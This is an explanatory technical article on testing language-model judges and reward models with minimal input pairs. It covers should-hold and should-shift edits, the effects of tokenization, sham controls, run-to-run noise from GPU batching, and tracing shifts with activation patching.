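# Testing language-model evaluators with minimal input changes and tracing what caused a shift in their output

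## What a minimal-change test of an evaluator is

A minimal-change test checks an automated evaluator of text by changing only one word, number, punctuation mark or space in its input and comparing its verdicts on the two versions. The two versions form a *minimal pair*. The evaluator's run on the original text is the *original run*, and its run on the edited text is the *edited run* (many papers call these the clean and corrupted runs). If the verdicts differ, the tester can trace the difference to the step that produced it, which may be in the software around the language model, in the reasoning the model writes before its verdict, or in the model's internal layers.

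An evaluator is any system that uses a language model to score, label or rank text. It includes the prompt, the model, the code that extracts the verdict and the rule that combines many verdicts into a reported number. Such systems now do much of the work that people once did. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) points out that they assign benchmark scores, select data for fine-tuning, supply signals for later stages of training and help decide whether to deploy a new model or prompt. If an evaluator changes its verdict because of a stray space, or fails to respond to a wrong number, the error affects all of these uses.

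### Kinds of evaluator

Most evaluators are *judges*, language models prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict in words or digits. A single-score (or "pointwise") judge rates one text on a scale. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, for example, tested judges that graded school students' argumentative essays from 1 to 6. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging to the collection of preferences, and single-score judging to rubric-based grading and educational feedback. Other judges return a label. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines judges that mark the full record of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe, a verdict that can determine whether the agent is put into use.

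A *reward model* returns a single number for a text, usually with no explanation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes it as a function R(q, a) of a query q and a candidate answer a, which developers fit to preference data so that the preferred answer in each comparison receives the higher number. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where that number guides the training of another language model. A reward model's criteria come from its training data and can't be read directly, whereas a judge's criteria are written in its prompt, where a user can change them for a new task.

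The form of the verdict limits what a test can detect. A pairwise verdict may stay the same after a real drop in quality if the edited answer was much better to begin with, and a rating from 1 to 5 may be too coarse to register a small fault. A reward model, by contrast, outputs a continuous number that will move a little after almost any edit, so the tester has to decide how large a movement counts as a change.

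### One evaluation from start to finish

The following invented example is used throughout. A judge rates a news summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy against the article it summarises. The article reports that a fire injured 12 people, and the summary contains the sentence "The fire injured 12 people." One edit changes 12 to 21 in that sentence, and another deletes the full stop.

The evaluation begins with a template, a fixed prompt with empty slots that software fills. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template for single scores. It has an opening line that assigns the role of expert evaluator, a scale and criteria, slots for the question and the response, and a required reply format that ends in a line beginning "Score:". *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) writes the procedure as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r the response, q the instruction to judge it, ⊕ the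 operation that joins them into one prompt, and J the verdict. In the fire example, p is the article, r the summary and q the accuracy rubric. Either edit changes only one or two characters of r, in a prompt that may be thousands of characters long.

A tokenizer then splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Some tokenizers treat "12" as one token and others as two.

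The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. At every token position there is a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which each layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If a₁, a₂ and so on stand for what the attention parts add at some position, and m₁, m₂ and so on for what the MLPs add, the vector there after L layers is

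h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h₀ is the starting vector. Themis and Prometheus, two open judges that Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied, have 32 layers each. The vector that a component produces at one position during a run is an *activation*. For the judge to catch a wrong casualty figure, information about the number in the summary and the number in the article has to meet somewhere in these layers and reach the end of the prompt, because the end of the prompt is where the reply starts.

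From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the reply consists of the rating alone, the probabilities that matter are those of the tokens "1" to "5". Vasava and Jiang rescale these five so that they sum to one and take their weighted average, the *expected rating*:

1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

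Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a rating. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to its input before producing the next, so the rating can depend on the reasoning as well as the original input. An edit to the original input can therefore affect the rating both directly and by changing the reasoning.

A parser, usually a few lines of code, finds the verdict in the reply and stores it as a number or label. In the last step, aggregation, software averages or otherwise combines the verdicts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind. Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, runs at temperature 0, so the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The judge must reply in JSON, a structured format that code can read, with a brief rationale followed by scores from 0 to 5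 on two dimensions. The main tables show these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If that conversion is linear, a one-point change in the judge's score for one answer becomes 20 points on that scale.

A change at one stage may not reach the next. Suppose the invented judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5 in the original run, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 after the edit from 12 to 21. The expected rating falls from 4.2 to 3.8. But "4" is the most probable token in both runs, so at temperature 0 the parser stores a 4 each time, and the reported average stays the same even though the model's probabilities changed.

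### What the comparison establishes

A minimal-change test works like a controlled experiment. An evaluator's output depends on its input, its settings and any randomness in the run. The tester holds the settings fixed and changes one thing in the input. If the output then shifts by more than it does between repeated runs on the same input (the *noise floor*), the change caused the shift. Comparing ordinary summaries cannot isolate a cause in this way, because summaries with wrong numbers may also be longer, clumsier or about harder articles than summaries with right ones. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their average ratings.

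A tester can run the same sentence through the same language model with and without an edit and compare the results. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, this avoids a problem in medical research, where no one can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. A single pair is therefore an experiment on that one text. A claim about an evaluator in general needs many pairs, over which the tester can report, for instance, the share on which the verdict changes (the *flip rate*).

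The comparison shows that the edit caused the change in rating, but not which property of the edit mattered. The number 21 contradicts the article, but it is also larger than 12. A judge that compares the summary with its source would lower the rating, and so would a judge that marks summaries down as casualty figures rise. The tester can distinguish between them with another pair, changing 12 to 21 in both the article and the summary. The summary stays accurate, so only the second judge would lower the rating.

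### Should-hold and should-shift edits

Before running a pair, the tester has to decide whether a good evaluator would change its verdict. A *should-hold edit* gives no reason for a different verdict, so a shift is an error. A *should-shift edit* makes the text better or worse by the rubric, so it is an error if the verdict stays the same. In the running example, deleting the full stop is a should-hold edit, and changing 12 to 21 is a should-shift edit.

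Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define the distinction formally. Let y\*(x, c) be the correct verdict on a text x under a criterion c, and let T be an edit. T is a should-hold edit if y\*(Tx, c) = y\*(x, c), and a should-shift edit if the two differ. (Their own terms are "construct-preserving" and "construct-changing".) Because the class depends on the correct verdict, the size of an edit doesn't determine it. A two-word change to a quantifier can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. The class also depends on the criterion. Deleting a full stop should affect a rating for punctuation but not one for accuracy. Ludwick and Hsiao give the example of adding relevant detail, which should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if it supplies something important that was missing. Nor can the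 class be determined from the edited sentence alone. If the article had reported 21 injured, the change from 12 to 21 would have been a correction, and the rating should have gone up. Chen and colleagues have human annotators decide the class, on the ground that using a model would amount to testing a model against itself.

A test needs edits of both classes, as the example of an evaluator that ignores its input and always answers "4" shows. The table compares it with two other invented evaluators.

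| Invented evaluator | Full stop deleted (should hold) | 12 changed to 21 (should shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "4" | 4, then 4: pass | 4, then 4: fail |
| Lowers its rating after any edit | 5, then 3: fail | 5, then 3: pass |
| Checks the summary against the article | 5, then 5: pass | 5, then 2: pass |

Chen and colleagues describe an evaluator by two proportions: S, the share of should-hold edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R, the share of should-shift edits after which it changes. The constant evaluator passes every should-hold test and fails every should-shift test, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. The evaluator that reacts to everything has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues do not combine S and R into one score because a plain average would give both evaluators 0.5.

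Real judges can lean towards giving constant verdicts. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows, and compared them at settings where S was at least 0.90. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of should-hold edits but changed it on only 31.9% of should-shift edits. These figures concern one rather subtle criterion, and a wrong casualty figure may well be easier to catch. R also counts verdict changes in the wrong direction, so it can overstate how well a judge responds. Ludwick and Hsiao's tests specify the direction. When an edit makes a text more toxic, its toxicity score must not fall by more than a small tolerance for noise. A constant evaluator would still pass, because its score doesn't change. The fire example calls for a stricter requirement, that the rating fall by more than the noise.

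Chen and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges had never measured the should-shift half. This claim seems too strong. Dev and colleagues' test suite includes rewritten responses that clearly violate the rubric, on which a reliable judge should reverse its decision. They also cite a 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues on which evaluators often missed deliberate reductions in quality. However, rewriting a response is a much larger change than altering one number.

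### Where the method comes from

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where two words that differ in one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", show that a language treats the two sounds as distinct. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, applied the idea to language models. They assembled 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Software engineers developed paired tests separately. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, used them to find faults in programs whose output was hard to check. For example, verifying that a route through a large network is the shortest is hard, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a mismatch exposes a fault. Ribeiro, Wu and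 colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach to language processing with CheckList, a testing method whose "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests correspond to should-hold and should-shift edits. One directional test appended phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. On Google's commercial service, the sentiment score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases, when it should not have risen. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to the test items of ten datasets, mostly to change the correct answer, and found performance up to 25% lower than on the original items. They also warned that such tests can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is right, because nobody can try every nearby input.

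Linguistic minimal pairs, metamorphic testing, CheckList and contrast sets all test behaviour by comparing outputs. Vig and colleagues also looked inside the model. They gave GPT-2 the opening "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14, and it rose to about 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". The proportional change in this ratio is the *total effect* of the edit. To find out how much of this effect ran through a particular component, they used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that can separate a drug's direct effect from, for example, the effect of the aspirin patients take because the drug gives them headaches. The *direct effect* is the change that remains when the input is edited but the component keeps its original value. The *indirect effect* is the change that appears when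 the input stays the same and only the component takes the value it would have had after the edit. Activation patching, the main tool for locating a reaction inside a model, uses the same kind of substitution. Vasava and Jiang have since applied activation patching to judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5, and some of their pairs swap numbers, much like the 12 and 21 in the fire example.

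## Making pairs of inputs that differ in one thing

To make a minimal pair, a tester chooses a place in the evaluator's input, changes one thing there, writes down how the evaluator should respond, and checks that the pair contains the intended change and no other. The tester does all of this before running the evaluator. Mistakes are hard to spot later because a badly made pair and a faulty evaluator can produce the same result, such as a verdict that changes when it should have stayed the same.

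### Where to edit

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, divides what a judge reads into four parts: the instructions, the rubric, the input to the system being judged, and that system's output. The tester edits one part and keeps the model, its settings and the parser fixed. In the fire example, the article is the input and the summary is the output. Layout and metadata can belong to any of the four parts, but they are worth testing separately.

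| Place of the edit | Edit in the fire example | Correct response | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged text | 12 becomes 21 in the summary | Lower rating | Whether the judge notices an error |
| Source text | 12 becomes 21 in the article | Lower rating | Whether the judge compares the summary with its source |
| Instructions or rubric | "Rate the summary" becomes "Score the summary" | Same rating | Whether the wording of the request affects the rating |
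| Layout | A blank line appears between two paragraphs of the summary | Same rating | Whether appearance affects the rating |
| Metadata | The byline names a different reporter | Same rating | Whether the supposed author affects the rating |

Editing the source text leaves the summary identical in both runs, so the summary's wording, length or fluency can't explain a fall in the rating. Hassell and colleagues compare eight testing systems and frameworks, including their own, and only two edit this part of the input. One of their edits adds to a user's question a requirement that the existing answer doesn't meet, which should lower the answer's score.

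Testers disagree about how much an edit can change the instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows typing errors, line breaks between sentences, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. It treats a full rewording of the prompt, or a new order for the rubric, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. Hassell and colleagues count both as edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. In a trial on 250 conversations, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scoring from 1 to 10, reordering the rubric changed the verdict in 15.9% of cases, against 4.0% when the judge ran again on unedited input. That result is useful to anyone who plans to rearrange a rubric, but reordering moves several criteria at once, so the stricter rule is better for tracing a shift to its cause.

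The position of an edit within a long text may matter too. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tests judges that rate how similar two documents are. It places small changes in meaning at different positions, inside different kinds and amounts of surrounding text, and runs every combination. A tester with fewer resources can keep the position fixed or at least record it.

### What to edit

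A changed number is the easiest should-shift edit to verify, because it can be checked against the source. Changing 12 to 21 also keeps the length and the digits the same. Edits to wording need more thought. Chen and colleagues, who test whether judges notice exaggerated scientific claims, distinguish edits that widen a claim ("this basin" becomes "all basins") from edits that make it more forceful (deleting "may", for instance). Both kinds involve only a few words and make the claim worse, but a judge could catch one and miss the other.

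When the rubric concerns content, edits to punctuation and spacing usually should not change a judge's output. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made three kinds of edit to French text: they dropped apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents, and replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. They left unchanged all numbers, the markers that structure each task, and any word whose meaning the question asks about. They were testing how well models answer questions and classify text, but the same method works for judges.

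Many published edits are much larger. Hassell and colleagues catalogue 16 should-hold and 7 should-shift edits, and a language model writes 19 of the 23. These include paraphrases, changes of tone and compressed versions, each of which alters many words. Such edits can show that a judge is unstable, but they leave dozens of possible causes.

### Writing down the expected result

Hassell and colleagues' tool attaches the expected result to every edit before the judge runs. Without an expected result, almost any outcome can look reasonable afterwards. For example, if a judge rates a longer version of a summary higher, a tester could call this either a bias towards length or a proper reward for detail.

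The expected effect of an edit has to follow from the rubric. In the trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the planning model that proposes edits left out length changes because the rubric gave credit for depth. The judge missed every edit that broke a required format. This may be a blind spot, but it would be the correct response if the rubric gave no credit for format.

The tester also has to decide in advance how large a score change counts as a shift. The same trial allowed a one-point change after a should-hold edit and counted any fall after a should-shift edit as a detection. A judge that took one point off after every edit would pass both tests. Using the same threshold for both kinds of edit prevents this.

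Testers can't always predict how an edit should change a judge's output. A text that already has the lowest rating can't be rated lower, so Hassell and colleagues skip such texts. They also make no should-shift edits for pairwise judges, because an answer can get worse and still win. A tester can instead have a pairwise judge compare the edited answer with the original, which should win.

### Why a one-character edit is often not a one-token edit

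The tester edits characters, which a tokenizer converts into tokens before the model receives them. The table shows how o200k_base, the tokenizer that OpenAI published for GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, splits some short fragments. The sign ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a line break.

| Fragment | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ␣12 | ␣ + 12 | 2 |
| ␣21 | ␣ + 21 | 2 |
| ␣␣12 | ␣ + ␣ + 12 | 3 |
| ␣strawberry | ␣strawberry | 1 |
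| ⏎strawberry | ⏎ + st + raw + berry | 4 |

Changing 12 to 21 replaces one token and leaves the rest in place. An extra space before the number adds a token and moves everything after it by one position. Replacing the space before "strawberry" with a line break turns one token into four, because this vocabulary has an entry for the word with a leading space but none for the word alone. Misspellings and unusual capitals can also split a word into several tokens.

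The effect of an edit on the tokens also depends on the text next to it. Deleting a full stop in the middle of a paragraph removes one token. At the end of a line, o200k_base encodes the full stop and the line break together, so deleting the full stop replaces one token with another and the count stays the same. Other tokenizers follow different rules. Qwen3's, for example, splits numbers into single digits, so "12" takes two tokens and changing 9 to 12 adds one. The tester therefore has to run the evaluator's own tokenizer on the whole prompt, including the template.

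Unequal token counts are a problem for activation patching, which copies an activation from a position in one run to the matching position in the other, but not for a test that only compares verdicts. If the edit adds a token at position 500, position 600 of the edited run holds the token that was at 599 in the original. Copying from 600 to 600 would then replace one token's activation with a different token's. Pairs with equal counts are safest for patching at individual positions after the edit, but a tester patching at the end of the prompt can match positions by counting backwards from the last token.

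Vasava and Jiang kept some pairs with unequal token counts by using a text-comparison program to match up the tokens on each side and leaving out tokens with no counterpart. Even so, the Llama-3 tokenizer split misspellings so inconsistently that some of their measurements on the judge Themis used about 20 spelling pairs, compared with 400 to 500 for error types that it split more consistently. Keeping only pairs with equal token counts leaves the misspellings that the tokenizer happens to split into the same number of tokens as the correct word, and these may not be typical.

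### Sham controls

Changing 12 to 21 in the summary makes it contradict the article, but the judge might react to any edit. A *sham control* is a second edit that changes the input about as much as the first but gives no reason for a different verdict. It separates the effect of the contradiction from the effect of editing the input at all.

One version makes an edit of the same size elsewhere. The tester might replace "people" with "persons" in the same sentence, after checking that the token counts match. If the rating falls here too, the judge is reacting to changed words in general. The other version makes the same edit in text that the rubric ignores. For example, if a line above the summary in the prompt reads "Desk 12", changing it to "Desk 21" swaps the same two digits but doesn't affect the summary's accuracy.

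In the earlier invented example, changing the casualty figure lowered the expected rating from 4.2 to 3.8. If changing the desk number lowers it from 4.2 to 4.1, and the two effects add up, then swapping the digits accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 drop and the contradiction accounts for the other 0.3.

Chen and colleagues use a broader set of controls, which vary only features such as a claim's register, clause order or formatting. They exclude edits that remove hedges such as "may", because these make the claim stronger and so change the correct verdict. If a judge changes its verdict on the controls more often than a preset limit allows, they call its response to the real edits uninterpretable.

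### Nominal dose and realised change

Studies that make several edits to each text usually set a *nominal dose*, such as a 30% chance of altering each word. The *realised change*, which is how much of the text differs afterwards, can be very different from that setting. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges reading noisy text, the same setting of 0.3 altered 16% of words when the rule removed punctuation and capitals, and 47% when it combined several kinds of noise. Comparing rules at the same nominal dose would therefore partly measure how much text each rule changed.

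Yu and colleagues report that they aimed to alter 5% and 10% of words with keyboard errors, and on average altered 5.00% and 10.14%. Their doses are nested, so the high-dose version keeps every edit from the low-dose version and adds at least one more. A difference in results between the two comes from the added edits, and cannot be due to the low dose happening to hit less important words.

Doubling the nominal severity of a change can leave the resulting text the same. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes a rule that pads an answer with repeated sentences. It adds s × (0.5 + s) sentences, rounded up, where s is the severity. The paper uses severities of 0.3 and 0.6. The formula as printed gives 0.24 and 0.66, so the rule adds one sentence in both cases.

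Even when each text receives a single edit, the size of the change varies, because the same keystroke can alter one token or four. For each pair, the tester should record the number of characters and tokens that differ, their positions, and the length of both versions.

### Fixed rules and BabelJudge

Testers can generate edits with fixed rules, with a language model or by hand. Fixed rules are easy to apply and repeatable. KC includes five, intended for any language: cut the last sentences of an answer, reorder its sentences, change its numbers by a random amount, remove names and other capitalised words, or add repeated sentences. The judge then sees the edited answer beside the original, in both orders. Because every rule is meant to make the answer worse, the judge should always prefer the original, so nobody has to label the pairs.

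KC applied the rules to ten answers in each of four languages and tested one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Excluding ties, the judge chose the original in 83.5% of Hindi verdicts and 66.0% of Swahili ones. The padding rule makes the worse answer longer, so it exposes judges that reward length. The padded answer won in 7.5% of English verdicts and 25% of Hindi ones.

However, the same code doesn't make the same edit in every language. The scripts of Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so a rule that matches capitals will miss names there. The rules also can't change a number in an answer without digits or reorder an answer of one sentence. If a rule changes nothing, the two candidates are identical and the label that prefers the original is wrong. The gap between languages could therefore come partly from the edits, and with ten answers per language, a few empty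 edits would make a visible difference. Of the five rules, only the one for numbers comes close to a minimal edit.

### Language models as editors

A language model can make edits that depend on meaning, such as replacing a name with another plausible name, but it may change something else as well. Vasava and Jiang asked GPT-4o to insert exactly one error into each summary and to return the new text with a list of the original words and their replacements. The list shows where the change is, and software can check it against the two texts. In hand checks of about 20 pairs per error type, 19 or 20 usually passed. Most failures were summaries returned unchanged because they contained no suitable target, and these are easy to filter out.

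The test's result can depend on which model writes the edits. Hassell and colleagues ran the same judges on the same types of edit, written once by Qwen3.8-Max and once by Kimi K3. Between the two editors, the rate at which judges changed their verdicts after should-hold edits differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the rate at which they detected lowered quality differed by 7.5 points. The largest gap was on answers to maths problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the errors written by Qwen3.8-Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3. A detection rate therefore depends on how obvious the editor made its errors, and it means little unless the reader knows which editor was used.

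Hand editing gives the most control, because a person can choose the one word that matters and see what else it affects, but it is slow. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the inputs by hand for their contrast sets. In most later work, a model writes the edits and people check them.

### The FBI benchmark and what followed

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, an early large collection of such pairs. It contains 2,400 edited answers, of which 1,884 are worse than the originals in one of 22 ways and 516 should receive the same score as the originals. Many of the errors are tiny, such as changing 1987 to 1887, "toxicity" to "tocixity", or the formula πr² to 2πr. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the answers and the errors. It sometimes made a different error from the one requested, or described an error in its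 explanation without putting it in the answer. Students with a background in language models therefore read every edited answer and classified it as valid, invalid or deserving no penalty.

With GPT-4-Turbo as a single-score judge that explained its ratings, the score stayed the same after 54% of edits to facts, 57% of edits that broke an instruction and 25% of edits to reasoning. Judges did better with a reference answer, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct's success in this setting came largely from strictness. It gave full marks to at most 5% of the flawed answers in any group, but also to only 13% of the answers with should-hold edits, which deserved no penalty.

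Those judges are now two years old, and later tools have widened the method. Dev and colleagues' harness adds edits that change only layout, and Hassell and colleagues extend testing to the instructions, the rubric and the question. Hassell and colleagues tested two 2026 judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which detected lowered quality 63% to 69% of the time in conversations and 41% to 68% of the time in maths answers. The edits differ from FBI's, so the figures don't measure progress since 2024, but they show that current judges still miss many deliberate errors.

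### Checking the pairs

Software can confirm that two texts differ in only one place, but a person has to judge whether the meaning changed only as intended. Small edits can also change the meaning in unintended ways that are easy to overlook.

A paraphrase meant to be neutral may drop a fact. If "The fire injured 12 people, two of them badly" becomes "The blaze hurt a dozen people", the paraphrase omits the severity of two injuries, so a lower rating for completeness would be correct. FBI could have this problem because Gemini-1.5-Pro paraphrased some of the answers whose scores should stay the same, and people checked only a sample of those paraphrases.

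A typing error may produce another real word. In one example from Ryu and colleagues, the noise rules turned "we do know" into "we do now". They designed the rules to preserve meaning but did not have people check the results. Removing French accents carries the same risk, since "où" (where) becomes "ou" (or). Yu and colleagues excluded known cases of this kind from the start and had reviewers look for others in context.

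A comma can also change the meaning of a sentence. "Police thanked the neighbours, who called at once" means that all the neighbours called. Without the comma, it means that police thanked only the neighbours who called. A tester who assumes that punctuation edits should never change a judge's output would count a correct change as an error.

Checking every pair by hand takes a lot of work, so many projects have language models screen the pairs first. Yu and colleagues had two models check all 4,200 of their sets, each containing an original and two edited versions. Reviewers then read the 26 sets that one model had rejected or not properly assessed, and a random sample of 210 others. Three reviewers voted on each set, and the team replaced four. Longer texts need closer checking. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o add violations to records of AI agents at work, and a reviewer had to change 14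 of the 16 results.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures how well a language model's screening of pairs agrees with people's judgments. Its test set has 529 pairs in which an edit was meant to change one aspect of a text, such as the opinion of the food or the service. The set deliberately includes a large share of failed edits, with 89 pairs in which most human readers thought the intended aspect had not changed. In 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority on whether each aspect had stayed the same, about as often as a single reader agreed with the rest. Qwen3-32B agreed less often, in 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that people did not see. A strong model can therefore replace one reader for this task, but the tester has to establish that for the particular model. The paper suggests doing this by planting known errors in pairs that have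 already passed screening and counting how many the model finds.

The model that checks the pairs should not be the judge under test, because it would miss the same errors in both roles. Chen and colleagues used three unrelated model families to write, verify and judge the edits. They also set in advance a minimum agreement of 0.75 among the human annotators who decided the direction of each edit. Whoever checks the pairs should finish before seeing any verdicts, because discarding pairs after a surprising result will bias the set for or against the evaluator.

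## Measuring the response against run-to-run noise

Once the pairs are ready, the tester runs both inputs in each pair and compares the outputs. The result depends on which output the tester records and how much that output varies between runs on the same input.

### What to record

A judge that rates from 1 to 5 offers three measures of its response. The *printed rating* is the digit in its reply. The expected rating is the probability-weighted average described earlier. The *logit difference* is the gap between the raw scores, or logits, of two candidate tokens, such as "4" and "2". The model turns a raw score z into a probability with the softmax function,

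pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The logit difference between "4" and "2" is therefore ln(p₄ / p₂), which a tester who has the probabilities can calculate.

The table shows all three measures for a new invented judge, which rates the summary of the fire more competently than the earlier judge did.

| Run | P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4), P(5) | Printed rating | Expected rating | Logit of "4" minus "2" | Logit of "5" minus "3" |
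|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.25 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| Full stop deleted | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.55, 0.20 | 4 | 3.90 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| 12 changed to 21 | 0.05, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 | 2.70 | −1.10 | −1.79 |

All the measures shift in response to the wrong number, but only two shift in response to the missing full stop, which moved 0.05 of probability from "5" to "3". The printed rating stays at 4, and the logit difference between "4" and "2" is also unchanged, because neither token's probability changed. A logit difference depends only on its two tokens, so the tester should choose them before seeing the results. Logit differences are a common choice for activation patching because they don't flatten out as a probability nears 0 or 1.

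It makes sense to record the printed rating alongside the expected rating, because most systems store and report the printed one. Before calculating the expected rating, the tester should check that the five rating tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the judge was about to write "The" or "Score", rescaling the probabilities of the five digits gives an expected rating based on tokens the judge was unlikely to print at that point. When a judge reasons before it rates, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so one run doesn't give its average response to the text.

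Some hosted models don't return probabilities. The tester can instead run the judge repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and average the printed ratings, but small shifts take many runs to detect. The ratings in the first two rows have a standard deviation of about 0.77, so detecting the 0.10 shift between those rows 80% of the time would take more than 900 runs of each version.

A reward model's score avoids this problem, but its scale is arbitrary, so a shift of 0.3 means little by itself. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the model's scores on ordinary texts gives a figure that the tester can compare across reward models.

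### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 4 to 1230 twice. Each time, it gets 1234 and stores 1230. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1238 and stores 1240.

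A graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers on many cores at once, and the cores finish unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this isn't the main reason the order of addition varies, although many people have assumed it is. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The small programs that do this arithmetic, called *kernels*, add in a fixed order when a language model produces text.

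However, that order depends on how much work arrives together. A server groups the requests of many users into a *batch*. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each row of numbers to one core, which adds it up alone. When the batch is small, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split a row among several cores and then add their subtotals. This changes the rounding, so the same prompt gets slightly different raw scores on a busy server than on a quiet one. Users can't see or control the load, so the variation looks random to them.

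*Vosti* (2026) describes how servers also split long prompts into chunks, reuse stored calculations from earlier requests and compute several candidate tokens in one step. All of these can change the calculation without changing the prompt. The order in which a kernel adds numbers also depends on the dimensions of the data it receives, so an edit that adds a token could alter the rounding as well as the text. Reruns of an identical prompt wouldn't reveal that effect, but a sham control with the same change in token count might.

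A fixed random seed controls the random draws of tokens at temperatures above 0. But as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, it usually can't control the batch, the numerical routines or the model version behind a hosted service. If the evaluator looks up documents or queries a live database, the tester also has to save the results and replay them so that both runs receive the same input.

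### How large the noise is

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities. They ran prompts through four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times per set-up on single GPUs, alongside varying numbers of other prompts. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the candidate tokens they followed, but the gap reached 5% for roughly 1% of them. Results were similar across the four models and four types of GPU.

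The large variations occurred at token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. This is because, with two candidate tokens, the softmax function turns a small change d in the logit difference into a change of about p(1 − p)d in the probability p. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, but a judge's rating often isn't. In the original run of the fire example, where "4" has a probability of 0.55, raising the logit of "5" by 0.1 would raise the expected rating from 4.00 to about 4.03.

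Such small shifts change a reply when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. At temperature 0, the first run produced "know" and the second "have", and everything after that word could then differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies diverged across the 12 combinations. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, that model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, compared with 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,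 which writes much shorter answers. A judge that reasons at length therefore has more chances to diverge than one that replies with a single digit. These figures include changes of hardware, so they overstate the variation a tester would see from reruns on one machine.

Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Their set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of GPUs, so it isn't safe to predict another evaluator's noise from either trend.

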